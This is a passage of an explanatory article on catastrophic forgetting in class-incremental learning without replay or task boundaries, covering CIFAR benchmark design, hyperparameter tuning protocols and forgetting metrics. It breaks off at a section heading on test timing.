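# Catastrophic forgetting in class-incremental learning without memory replay or task boundaries: what is measured and which methods survive

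## What is the learner asked to do, and what do the two bans rule out?

In class-incremental learning, a classifier learns its classes in successive groups and must end up telling all of them apart. This is a problem in continual learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with data whose distribution changes over time. A photo-sorting program might learn airplanes and cats first, trucks and dogs some weeks later, and then have to sort photographs of any of the four. Ordinary neural networks do badly at this because training on the later classes erases most of what they learned about the earlier ones.

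The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes saved old images, or generated imitations of them, into the new training data. The strict form of the problem bans both replay and any use of task boundaries. A task is a group of classes whose training data arrives together, and a task boundary is the point in training where one task ends and the next begins. Many methods respect one of these bans, but far fewer respect both.

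### The classifier and what it forgets

A neural image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, φ, turns an image x into a vector of numbers, its features. The head, a matrix W with one column per class, turns the features into one score per class:

$$z = W^\top \phi(x)$$

The scores can take any value. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one, so that a class can gain probability only if others lose it:

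$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the scores for cat, dog and truck are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the image shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a truck. Each training step adjusts W and the weights inside φ to lower the loss on the current images, without counting the loss on images that are no longer available.

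Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid and drastic loss of earlier learning when a network is trained on something new. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated it in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. Researchers had expected some interference between old and new learning, but *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts an early guess that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*,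 found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in networks that studied items one after another. The forgetting does not happen because the network lacks room, since the same network can learn both sets when their examples are mixed together.

### Three versions of the problem

How much damage forgetting does depends on what the learner must answer at test time. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, used that question to sort the field's experiments into three scenarios, whose names are still used. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, can illustrate all three. Suppose the first task contains airplanes and cats, and the second contains trucks and dogs. After training on both, the learner receives a photograph of a dog.

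In task-incremental learning, the photograph comes with its task identity, a label saying which task it belongs to. Here the label gives the second task, so the learner only has to choose between truck and dog, two classes it was trained on together. It could even use a separate network for each task, and would then forget nothing.

In domain-incremental learning, the learner isn't told the task identity, but the possible answers are the same in every task. Here the question would be "vehicle or animal?". Both tasks include examples of both answers, so the learner can classify the dog correctly without knowing its task, and it never has to tell a dog from a cat.

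In class-incremental learning, the learner is not given the task identity and must label each image as an airplane, cat, truck or dog. It therefore has to distinguish cats from dogs, although no stretch of training contained both. During training on dogs, the loss could lower the cat score on pictures of dogs, but there were no pictures of cats on which to keep the cat score high. The learner has to solve each task and also, in effect, infer which task an image belongs to.

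*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) formally defines each case by the mapping the learner must acquire. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the images, $\mathcal{C}$ the tasks and $\mathcal{Y}$ the labels within a task. The mapping is $\mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{Y}$ in the task-incremental case, $\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ in the domain-incremental case and $\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{Y}$ in the class-incremental case, where the learner must predict the task instead of being given it.

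Their experiments suggest that a method's accuracy can depend heavily on which set of rules applies. They divided CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, into ten tasks of ten classes and ran the same methods under each set of rules, with convolutional layers that they had pretrained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reached 76.3% under task-incremental rules, close to the 78.8% of joint training on all classes at once. Under class-incremental rules, EWC reached only 8.2%, compared with 49.8% for joint training and 7.7% for fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting.

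Van de Ven and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain this. A network can preserve what it knew about cats and airplanes and add what it needs for dogs and trucks without ever comparing cats with dogs. That comparison is necessary, and replay lets the network make it during training. The alternative is to keep a template for each class, such as its average feature vector, and compare the templates when a test image arrives. If this is right, a ban on replay pushes the learner towards templates.

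### Stored images, task identity and task boundaries

The definition of class-incremental learning specifies only what information the learner has at test time. It doesn't specify whether the learner may keep old images, or whether it receives a signal during training when a new task begins. Papers often conflate these separate questions.

*Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* (Zeno, Golan and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes continual-learning settings by four questions: whether the tasks have well-defined boundaries, whether the learner knows the task identity in training, whether it knows it at test, and whether the tasks share output units. Van de Ven and Tolias state explicitly that the original three scenarios all assume clear boundaries in training. Later work extended the scenarios to streams in which one task gradually changes into another, so a class-incremental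 learner may or may not have task boundaries.

The term "task-agnostic" is especially confusing because papers use it in different senses. Zeno and colleagues use it for learning in which task boundaries are unknown in both training and testing. In *GRID* (2025), a paper on language models, task-agnostic inference means only that no task identifier is available at test time. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning*, also withhold task identity only at test time. Their training procedure gives each task its own add-on module and its own section of the head, freezes a copy of the previous network at each transition, and recalculates class statistics after each task. All of these steps require knowing where a task ends. Class-incremental learning, as usually defined, already withholds task identity at test time, so "task-agnostic"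 in this second sense adds nothing to "class-incremental".

"Rehearsal-free," by contrast, means that the learner keeps no old data, but it doesn't specify whether the learner is given task boundaries. For example, *Rehearsal-Free Modular and Compositional Continual Learning for Language Models* (2024) states that its class-incremental version provides task identities during training.

In online continual learning, where the learner sees each training image once, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Rehearsal-free and Task-free Online Continual Learning With Contrastive Prompt*, found that most methods ignore task boundaries but store images, while the few that store no images rely on boundaries. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, reviewed representative benchmarks and found that all of them fix whether the learner is told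 which task it is on and when the task changes, but that their descriptions do not always state these rules. The surest way to tell whether a method uses task boundaries is to look in its algorithm for a step that runs "after each task".

### What the strict setting still allows

The learner still receives a correct label with every training image. It may count how many images of each class it has seen. (Labels do leak something: the arrival of a class never seen before is itself a hint that the task has changed.)

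It may also keep summaries. The usual term for methods that store no earlier images is exemplar-free, and two recent definitions agree on what it covers. Both *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) and *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) forbid raw inputs from earlier tasks and permit one prototype per class, the mean of its feature vectors. A learner can classify with prototypes alone by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean. It can also build them up as the data arrives. If a class has mean μ after n images, and m new images with features $z_1, \dots, z_m$ come in, the new mean is

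$$\mu' = \frac{n\mu + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i}{n + m}$$

The update uses the label and the count and needs no task boundary. If the feature extractor is frozen, the resulting mean is exact regardless of the order of the images. If the extractor keeps training, the old mean describes features that the network no longer produces, a problem known as feature drift.

Covariances, which record how a class's features spread around the mean and vary together, accumulate in the same way but take far more memory. For a feature extractor with 512 outputs, a common size, a prototype takes about two kilobytes, less than one CIFAR image. A full covariance matrix for one class takes about a megabyte, the size of about 340 CIFAR images, or half that if the learner stores each symmetric pair of entries only once. A CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images, so an exemplar-free method can use more memory than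 a method that stores a large share of them.

Using a frozen network breaks neither ban, whether its weights are random or pretrained. The source of those weights is one of three points on which practice varies.

- **Generated images.** *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) puts both terms in its title, on the reasoning that a synthetic image is not a stored one. Van de Ven and colleagues, in the 2024 chapter, treat generative replay as replay but add that it often works as a form of distillation, because an earlier version of the network supplies the labels. Under a ban on replay as such, generated images are out.
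- **A copy of the old network.** The copy contains no images. Something must decide when to take it, however, and in the standard methods that is the end of a task. A copy refreshed every thousand steps regardless of the data would escape the objection.
- **A pretrained network.** It satisfies both bans to the letter. The dispute is over what it imports, since a network trained on a large outside collection may already separate classes that the stream has yet to present. Cold start is the term for beginning with neither a pretrained network nor a large first task.

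### What each family of methods needs

Van de Ven and colleagues (in the 2022 comparison) and Korte and colleagues describe what the main families of methods keep and when they act. The families compare as follows on the three kinds of information.

| Family | Keeps old images? | Needs task identity at test? | Needs task boundaries in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts of the network for each task | No | Yes | Yes |
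| Weight penalties, such as EWC | No | No | Yes, to measure which weights mattered |
| Distillation, which holds new outputs close to those of the old network | No | No | Yes, to save the old network |
| Replay of stored images | Yes | No | Often, to update the store; most online versions do without |
| Replay of generated images | No, but makes new ones | No | Usually, to save the generator |
| Prototypes with a feature extractor that keeps training | No | No | Usually, to correct for feature drift |
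| Class statistics on a frozen feature extractor | No | No | No |

Only the last family satisfies both bans by design, though individual methods in other families can too. For example, the Bayesian gradient descent of Zeno and colleagues is a weight-based method, but it updates each weight and its estimated uncertainty at every step, so it needs no signal that a task has ended.

### Why impose the bans, and the case against them

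Authors most often cite privacy as their reason for not storing images. A hospital or phone application may have no right to keep the pictures it used to train its classifier. This is a good reason, but deleting the images does not fully protect privacy, because researchers can invert a trained classifier to synthesise pictures that resemble its training data. The other common reason is limited memory, especially on small devices that do their own training.

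The ban on task boundaries has a different rationale. Wang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect clear boundaries in data that the learner processes in a single pass. Korte and colleagues go further, arguing that a natural stream has no built-in division into tasks, that the experimenter chooses the divisions, and that different choices change the measured forgetting. A method that acts at boundaries therefore depends on something that may not exist outside the benchmark. Some applications do supply boundaries, though. For example, a shop that adds a batch of new products every quarter knows when the classes change.

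Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, dispute the memory argument. Benchmarks that permit replay typically allow 20 stored images per class, about 4% of the training data, and Cho and colleagues consider such limits unrealistic. By their figures, a terabyte of cloud storage costs less than $25 a month, while a machine with eight A100 graphics processors can cost more than $30 an hour. They argue that developers should economise on computation instead. In their CIFAR-100 experiments with ten tasks, plain replay with a large store of past examples beat more elaborate methods and needed much less computation for training. Slow learning of new classes then replaced forgetting as the main difficulty.

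They are right about storage for data of this size. The entire CIFAR-100 training set is about 150 megabytes, which at their price costs less than a cent a month to keep. Anyone with the legal right to hold the images and a data centre to hold them in should keep them. The ban on stored images is worth studying for cases where the legal right or the space is missing, and CIFAR is a stand-in for those cases. Cheap storage doesn't remove the reason for the ban on boundaries, because a learner with unlimited storage may still have nobody to tell it that the classes have changed.

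## How is CIFAR turned into a test of this kind?

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, each with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. Neither dataset has any order in time, so the experimenter has to impose one, and how they do so can change a score more than the choice of method does.

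### Dividing the classes

*Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (Lee, Hellan and colleagues, 2024) uses the most common splits, which divide CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten. Other papers split CIFAR-100 into 20, 50 or 100 equal tasks. A common shorthand is "Base-x, Inc-y", where x is the number of classes in the first task and y is the number each later task adds, except that Base-0 means the first task is the same size as the others.

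| Dataset | Division | Shorthand | Training images per task | Pairs of classes that share a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 tasks of 2 | Base-0, Inc-2 | 10,000 | 5 of 45 (11%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 tasks of 10 | Base-0, Inc-10 | 5,000 | 450 of 4,950 (9%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 tasks of 5 | Base-0, Inc-5 | 2,500 | 200 of 4,950 (4%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 tasks of 2 | Base-0, Inc-2 | 1,000 | 50 of 4,950 (1%) |
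| CIFAR-100 | 100 tasks of 1 | Base-0, Inc-1 | 500 | none |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 classes, then 5 tasks of 10 | Base-50, Inc-10 | 25,000, then 5,000 | 1,450 of 4,950 (29%) |

The last column matters because class-incremental learning is hard mainly where the learner must separate classes it never saw together. This applies to 91% of all class pairs in the ten-task division, and to every pair when each task contains one class.

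Base-50, Inc-10 is a much easier problem than a cold start. The learner first trains normally on half the dataset, so its feature extractor has learned from 25,000 varied images before there is anything to forget. It can then freeze the extractor and lose fairly little. A learner that classifies its first 50 classes with 70% accuracy and then stops learning still scores 35% over all 100 classes, whereas one that stops after a first task of ten classes cannot score above 10%. A score on one design is therefore a poor guide to performance on the other. *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first design "learning from half" and the second "learning from scratch".

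### Building one stream

The procedure for CIFAR-10 goes as follows.

1. Set a random seed and draw a random order of the ten classes, for example airplane, cat, truck, dog, frog, ship, bird, automobile, horse, deer.
2. Cut the list into consecutive pairs. The first task is airplane and cat, the second truck and dog, and so on.
3. Collect the 10,000 training images of airplanes and cats, shuffle them, and feed them to the learner in small batches.
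4. Test the learner on the 2,000 test images of airplanes and cats.
5. Do the same for each later task, always testing on every class seen so far. After trucks and dogs the test covers 4,000 images in four classes, and after the fifth task it covers all 10,000.

Van de Ven and colleagues draw a new class split for every seed, which is sensible because the split alone can change the score. The experimenter's code divides the classes into tasks, but a boundary-free learner receives only one labelled batch after another, with nothing to mark where one pair of classes ends and the next begins. The experimenter can pause training to test the learner, as long as the pause changes nothing inside it.

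### One pass or many

In the CIFAR-100 experiments of van de Ven and colleagues, each task lasted 5,000 batches of 256 images. A task has only 5,000 different images, so the network was trained on each of them about 256 times. In a single-pass stream, which most papers call "online", a network is trained on each image once. With batches of ten, a common choice, all of CIFAR-100 takes 5,000 batches, or 500 per task.

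Low scores can mean different things in the two designs. After one pass, a network may do badly on a class because it never learned the class properly. After hundreds of passes, it has learned each task thoroughly, but it has also had far more updates that could overwrite what it learned from earlier tasks.

Repeated passes over a task's data are also hard to reconcile with the bans on memory replay and task boundaries. In a benchmark, the experimenter repeats the data, so the learner breaks neither rule by receiving it again. But a device in the field would have to store all the images of the current task and know when the task was complete. Training schedules can also depend on task boundaries. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) includes schedules that lower the learning rate, which scales each weight update, at set fractions of each task's training. These schedules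 have to restart when a new task begins. A single pass at a constant learning rate avoids both problems.

### Streams without sharp boundaries

Classes can also replace one another gradually. Van de Ven and colleagues describe sharp and gradual streams with one formula:

$$e_t[i] \sim \sum_{c} p_c^{t,i}\, D_c$$

Here $e_t[i]$ is image i of batch t, $D_c$ is the set of images in task c, and $p_c^{t,i}$ is the probability of drawing the image from that task. In a standard stream, the current task has probability 1 and the rest have 0. At the boundary, the current task's probability drops to 0 and the next task's rises to 1. To make this change gradual, the experimenter could lower the first task's probability from 1 to 0 over 200 batches while raising the second's from 0 to 1. Halfway through, a batch of ten would contain about five images from each.

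Gaussian-scheduled CIFAR-100 applies this idea to single classes. Each class has a bell curve centred on its own moment $m_c$, and its share of a batch is the height of its curve divided by the sum of all the heights:

$$p_c^t = \frac{e^{-(t-m_c)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-(t-m_j)^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

The width σ controls how much the classes overlap. If σ equals the distance between neighbouring centres, a class makes up about 40% of the stream at its peak, its two neighbours about 24% each, and the next two about 5% each. With a very small σ the classes arrive one at a time, and with a very large σ the stream is close to ordinary shuffled training. Koh, Seo and colleagues, in *Online Boundary-Free Continual Learning by Scheduled Data Prior*, use "boundary-free" for streams whose distribution changes continuously. The term is more useful for describing methods, since a boundary-free method can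 also run on a stream with sharp boundaries.

Unlike in both of these designs, where a class eventually disappears for good, some classes in a blurry stream keep coming back. *Online Continual Learning on Class Incremental Blurry Task Configuration with Anytime Inference* (2021) introduced the best-known version, i-Blurry, which also allows tests at any moment instead of only after each task. Some classes are disjoint, meaning that all their images arrive in one task. The others are blurry, meaning that each has a home task but a few of its images appear in every other task. *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (2023) calculates that, with T tasks and a blurring level M, a class with n training images supplies n − (T − 1)M images in its home task and M in each other task. For a CIFAR-100 class with ten tasks and M = 10, this gives 410 images in the home task and ten in each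 of the other nine.

*Online Class Incremental Learning on Stochastic Blurry Task Boundary* (Moon, Park and colleagues, 2023) introduces Si-Blurry, which also makes the number of classes per task random. According to *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026), the experimenter assigns both disjoint and blurry classes to tasks at random, then scatters a fixed share of the blurry classes' images across all tasks. Moon and colleagues make half the classes blurry and scatter 10% of those classes' images. On CIFAR-100 that is 2,500 images, or 5% of the stream. The other 95% still arrive in blocks, so a method that acts at the nominal task boundaries would still act at nearly the right times.

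Blurring tends to make the problem easier, because the stream then includes new images of old classes. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2021) varied the overlap on CIFAR-10. Plain replay scored 23.1% when the average batch contained one class and 34.4% when it contained five. Moon and colleagues found a similar pattern with DualPrompt, which stores no images and trains small added inputs, called prompts, for a frozen pretrained network. It finished at 48.7% when every class was disjoint, 56.8% when half were, and 72.3% when none were, although the last figure varied by about nine points between seeds. Scores from blurry streams are therefore not comparable with scores from streams in which old classes never return.

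By contrast, randomly varying group sizes lowered DualPrompt's final accuracy, from 64.9% on i-Blurry to 56.8% on Si-Blurry. Two methods with 2,000 stored images scored almost the same on both benchmarks. With only one method without storage, this is weak evidence that benchmarks with equal tasks may overstate the accuracy of learners that cannot replay.

### When group sizes vary

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of group size with a Free-Flow version of CIFAR-100, in which between 1 and 15 new classes arrive at each step. They compared it with streams of equal tasks that had the same class order and number of steps, so only the division of classes into steps differed. All four methods without pretrained networks were less accurate on the Free-Flow version. The replay method iCaRL reached 43.0% at the end of the stream, compared with 49.8% on equal tasks. DER, MEMO and TagFex, which enlarge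 the network as classes arrive, lost between 1.9 and 2.6 points.

Methods built on pretrained networks also lost accuracy. On a dataset of car photographs, CL-LoRA fell from 61.3% to 21.2% and MoAL from 62.4% to 25.4%, while two others lost 3.6 and 8.9 points. Many methods did worst when the groups grew over time, although CL-LoRA did especially badly when they shrank. *Semantic Prompting with Image-Token for Continual Learning* (2024) likewise found that three prompt methods did well with equal or shrinking groups and worse with growing or fluctuating ones. It attributes this to the methods fitting their prompts closely to the first task, which helps when that task has many classes.

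Part of the trouble comes from the standard loss, which is a mean over the images in a batch, so a class that supplies $n_c$ of the $B$ images has weight $n_c/B$. A new class that arrives alone gets all the weight available to new classes, while each of fifteen that arrive together gets about a fifteenth of it. Xu and colleagues averaged the loss within each class and then across classes, which raised iCaRL from 43.0% to 45.3%. A strict learner could do the same, since the calculation needs only the labels in the current batch. Xu and colleagues recovered another four points by rescaling the head's weights after each step, but this requires knowing when the step has ended.

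Free-Flow streams still have discrete steps, and the methods without pretrained networks could store some old images, so these results do not measure strict learners. A strict learner that classifies only by the class means of features from a frozen network should be unaffected, since those means do not depend on the order of the images.

### Choices that change the score but not the method

A network can have one output per class from the start, or its output layer can expand as new classes appear. Van de Ven and colleagues kept all 100 outputs active throughout and found that expanding the output layer instead made little difference. Neither option needs task boundaries, because an expanding network can add an output when the first label of a new class appears.

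*Universal Incremental Learning* (2025) sets the score of every class outside the current task to minus infinity during training, which gives those classes a probability of zero. While the network trains on trucks and dogs, the loss therefore doesn't push down the cat score. This protects old classes, but the learner must know which classes are in the current task, and the paper states that its method assumes explicit task boundaries. The method also fails with one class per task, because the only remaining output always has probability 1, so the loss is zero and the network learns nothing.

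The network and the treatment of the images can matter even more. With plain replay on ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes, van de Ven and colleagues measured 37.6% with 100 stored images per class, while Lee and colleagues measured 51.0% with about half as many. The second score is higher than even the 49.8% that van de Ven and colleagues measured for joint training. They used a partly frozen network and no augmentation (random alterations to the training images). Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a larger standard network, and augmented the images with random crops and horizontal flips. Differences in training length and tuning may also have contributed. A score is much easier to interpret beside the joint-training score for the same network and training recipe.

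### Settings chosen with data from the whole stream

Every method has hyperparameters, settings that the experimenter chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Experimenters usually choose them by running the whole stream once for each candidate setting and keeping the one with the best final accuracy on held-out images. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) argues that this violates the single-pass rule and produces results that a real application could not reproduce. This way of tuning also lets images from the last task influence how the network trains on the first.

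Lee and colleagues measured this advantage by comparing whole-stream tuning with four alternatives: tuning once on the first task, tuning again on each new task, and two versions of per-task tuning that also use images from earlier tasks. No scheme was consistently best. In class-incremental tests with equal tasks, tuning on the first task alone lowered accuracy by an average of 0.62 percentage points compared with whole-stream tuning. With 20 tasks of two to ten classes each, the loss was 0.39 points. First-task tuning also required far less training. For a method with 90 candidate settings and a stream of ten tasks, it means training on about 100 tasks, against about 900 for whole-stream tuning. The choice of settings still mattered, since accuracy varied widely across the candidates.

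First-task tuning is also the only one of the five schemes that comes close to satisfying the bans on both replay and task boundaries. It keeps no old images, and the first few thousand images of the stream could be used in place of the first task. But all five methods that Lee and colleagues tested used replay, with 5,120 stored images. Tuning on the first task could fail badly for a method such as EWC, because its penalty has no earlier learning to protect during that task and every penalty strength gives the same result.

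Cha and Cho avoid this problem by tuning a method on one set of classes and testing it on another. For CIFAR-100, they split the dataset into two halves of 50 classes and built practice streams from the first half. They tried 30 random combinations of settings on five class orders each, then tested the best combination on streams built from the second half. A penalty can be tuned this way because forgetting occurs during training on the practice streams.

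Across more than 8,000 experiments, most leading methods failed to reach their reported performance. Among methods without pretrained networks, all of which stored images, DER from 2021 generally beat the newer FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO, and BEEF's training failed completely on some seeds. Among methods with pretrained networks, the newer EASE often did worse than RanPAC, although RanPAC was unstable in some tests. Cha and Cho list several well-known papers in which tuning was done directly on the test images.

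The two studies are compatible. Lee and colleagues found that the tuning scheme lowers a given method's performance only slightly on average when the trial and the test use the same dataset. Cha and Cho asked whether the ranking of methods holds on new classes. When the leading methods are a point or two apart, small gains from tuning can change their order. For replay-free methods, tuning on separate classes is the better protocol because it can set a penalty without using later data from the stream.

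### Checking a reported run

These questions help to establish whether a run was really replay-free and boundary-free. The answers are often in the code or an appendix.

- Does the learner keep any images after their task has passed? Besides a replay buffer, look for an image generator and for validation images from earlier tasks.
- Does anything happen when a task ends? Besides the method's own steps, look for a learning-rate schedule that restarts or an optimiser that resets.
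- Does the training loss cover only the current task's classes? If so, the learner is using task identity.
- Who repeats the data? If the learner makes several passes over a task, it must hold that task's images and know when they are complete.
- Did the experimenters choose the settings by running the test stream repeatedly? That breaks neither ban during the run itself, but it lets later tasks influence the result.
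- Does the learner treat the first appearance of a new label as a boundary? It may use labels in this way, but a result on a blurry stream will show how far it depends on classes arriving in clean blocks.
- Would the result be the same if the code received the whole stream as one undivided list of labelled batches? If the method cannot run on such a list, it is not boundary-free.

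## How are final accuracy and forgetting calculated, and what can each hide?

Most scores in this field come from one triangular table of test results. After each task, the experimenter tests the learner separately on every task seen so far. The entry $a_{i,j}$ is the percentage of task j's test images that the learner labels correctly after training on task i, when choosing among all classes from tasks 1 to i. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed recording results this way. The table works for boundary-free methods too, since only the experimenter needs to know where tasks end.

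Here is an invented example with three tasks of equal size:

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | | | 90.0 |
| Task 2 | 60 | 88 | | 74.0 |
| Task 3 | 30 | 55 | 86 | 57.0 |

### Four numbers from one table

The mean of row t is the accuracy over all classes seen after t tasks:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} a_{t,j}$$

Final accuracy is $A_T$, the mean of the last row, which is 57.0% here. Average incremental accuracy is the mean of all the row means, here (90 + 74 + 57)/3 = 73.7%:

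$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t$$

The usual measure of forgetting comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. For each task except the last, it takes the best accuracy the learner ever had on that task, subtracts the accuracy at the end, and averages the results:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{i<T} a_{i,j} - a_{T,j}\Big)$$

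Task 1 fell from 90 to 30 and task 2 from 88 to 55, so F is (60 + 33)/2 = 46.5 points. Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced, starts instead from the accuracy just after the task's own training:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}\big)$$

In the example, backward transfer is −46.5, which is the forgetting score with the sign reversed. The two measures differ in magnitude when later training improves an old task. Chaudhry and colleagues describe a task whose accuracy goes from 70% to 80%, then to 60% and 50%. Forgetting is 30 points because it is measured from the 80% peak, while backward transfer is −20 because it is measured from the initial 70%.

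Papers do not use these names consistently. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) defines average forgetting as backward transfer with its sign reversed. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on malware classification, averages backward transfer over every later test instead of using only the last. For the example above, that gives (−30 − 60 − 33)/3 = −41.0.

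Final accuracy is also ambiguous when tasks differ in size, because the mean over tasks can then differ from the mean over images. The Base-50, Inc-10 learner that stops after its first task classifies 35% of all test images correctly but averages only 11.7% over the six tasks. Averaging over images is better, since the aim is to tell all the classes apart.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also define forward transfer, which uses accuracy on tasks the learner has not reached yet. It is of little use here because a learner that picks only from classes it has seen scores zero on every future task.

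### When low forgetting means that little was learned

A little algebra connects final accuracy with forgetting. Let P be the mean of each task's best accuracy, counting the last task at its final value. Then

$$A_T = P - \frac{T-1}{T}F$$

In the example, P is 88, and subtracting two-thirds of 46.5, which is 31, leaves 57. A learner can therefore have low forgetting either because it kept what it learned or because P was low and it had little to lose. A learner that learned nothing would have an F of zero.

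In experiments by Wang and colleagues, DualPrompt forgot five times as much as Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a distillation method, but its final accuracy was three times as high. After a single pass over CIFAR-100 in ten groups of classes, LwF had an F of only 13.76 points and a final accuracy of 9.54%. The formula puts its P at about 22%, so LwF did badly on the average task even at its best. DualPrompt, with every step that relies on task identity removed, had an F of 72.12 points, a final accuracy of 30.05% and a P of about 95%.

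Chaudhry and colleagues proposed a companion measure for this problem, intransigence, meaning the inability to learn new classes. It compares the learner's accuracy on the newest task with that of a reference model trained on tasks 1 to k together:

$$I_k = a^*_k - a_{k,k}$$

Here $a^*_k$ is the reference model's accuracy on task k. In their class-incremental test on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, a streamlined version of EWC had 3 points of forgetting, 17 points of intransigence on the tenth task, and a final accuracy of 23.1%. When they stored 25 images per class and halved the strength of the penalty, forgetting rose to 27 points, but intransigence fell to −5 and final accuracy rose to 33.6%. Ranking the two versions by F alone would therefore favor the one with lower final accuracy.

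### When forgetting is positive and nothing has changed

F can also be too high. Wang and colleagues tested a nearest-class-mean classifier on a frozen pretrained network. Its F was 9.35 points, even though nothing it had stored about a class changed after that class's images had gone by.

The cause is competition from later classes. After the first group, the learner has to pick one of ten classes, and at the end it has to pick one of a hundred. It labels an image x of class y correctly only if

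$$\lVert \phi(x)-\mu_y \rVert < \lVert \phi(x)-\mu_c \rVert \quad \text{for every other class } c \text{ seen so far}$$

Each new class adds another mean that an old image must not be closer to, and all the earlier comparisons still apply. A cat photograph that was nearest to the cat mean may be nearer to the dog mean once dogs are added, but a photograph that was already misclassified can never become correct. Accuracy on an old task can therefore only stay level or fall, and all 9.35 points of forgetting come from having more classes to tell apart. With weaker pretrained features, the same classifier had an F of 12.56 because the classes overlapped more, so more old images were misclassified as new classes.

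A joint-training reference at every step can separate competition from real forgetting. The experimenter trains a fresh model on task 1, another on tasks 1 and 2 together, and so on, then tests each one on every task it has seen. These models see all their classes together, so they have no earlier learning to lose. Write $a^*_{i,j}$ for their accuracies. The excess loss on task j is the learner's drop minus the reference's drop:

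$$\big(a_{j,j}-a_{T,j}\big) - \big(a^*_{j,j}-a^*_{T,j}\big)$$

Suppose that in the three-task example the reference's accuracy on task 1 falls from 90% with that task alone to 78% with all three tasks present, and its accuracy on task 2 falls from 89% to 80%. Competition then explains an average of 10.5 of the 46.5 points of forgetting, and learning in sequence explains the other 36. For class means on a frozen network, joint and sequential training produce the same classifier, so the excess is zero.

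The split is imperfect because a jointly trained feature extractor may improve as it sees more classes, which would offset some of the competition. The references also take a lot of compute to train. For ten equal tasks, they use 5.5 times as many training images as one joint run over the whole dataset, and for a hundred, about 50 times as many. Chaudhry and colleagues accept an approximate reference when a full one would take too much compute.

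Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, offer a cheaper way to remove competition, which is to keep the question fixed. Let $b_{t,k}$ be the accuracy over the test images of tasks 1 to k after training on task t, when the experimenter ignores the scores of all classes outside those k tasks. Cumulative forgetting is

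$$F_\Sigma = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{i \le T} b_{i,k} - b_{T,k}\Big)$$

They applied both measures to a replay method on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks. With 20 stored images per class, ordinary forgetting was 28.8 points and cumulative forgetting was 0.4 points. They conclude that forgetting is not the main reason accuracy falls in class-incremental learning, and that poor transfer of knowledge between tasks may matter more.

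That conclusion holds for their replay method, but extending it to learners without replay would be risky. Suppose a learner starts calling every cat a truck after it has trained on trucks. The test of the first task ignores truck scores, so the learner may still rank cat above airplane and show no cumulative forgetting. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues had largely corrected this bias towards new classes by retraining the head on a balanced set of stored images after each task, which a strict learner cannot do. Cumulative forgetting can also be low when final accuracy is poor. With five stored images per class, cumulative forgetting was 1.6 points, but final accuracy was 19.1%, compared with 66.8% when the method kept all the data.

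### How the timing of tests changes an average

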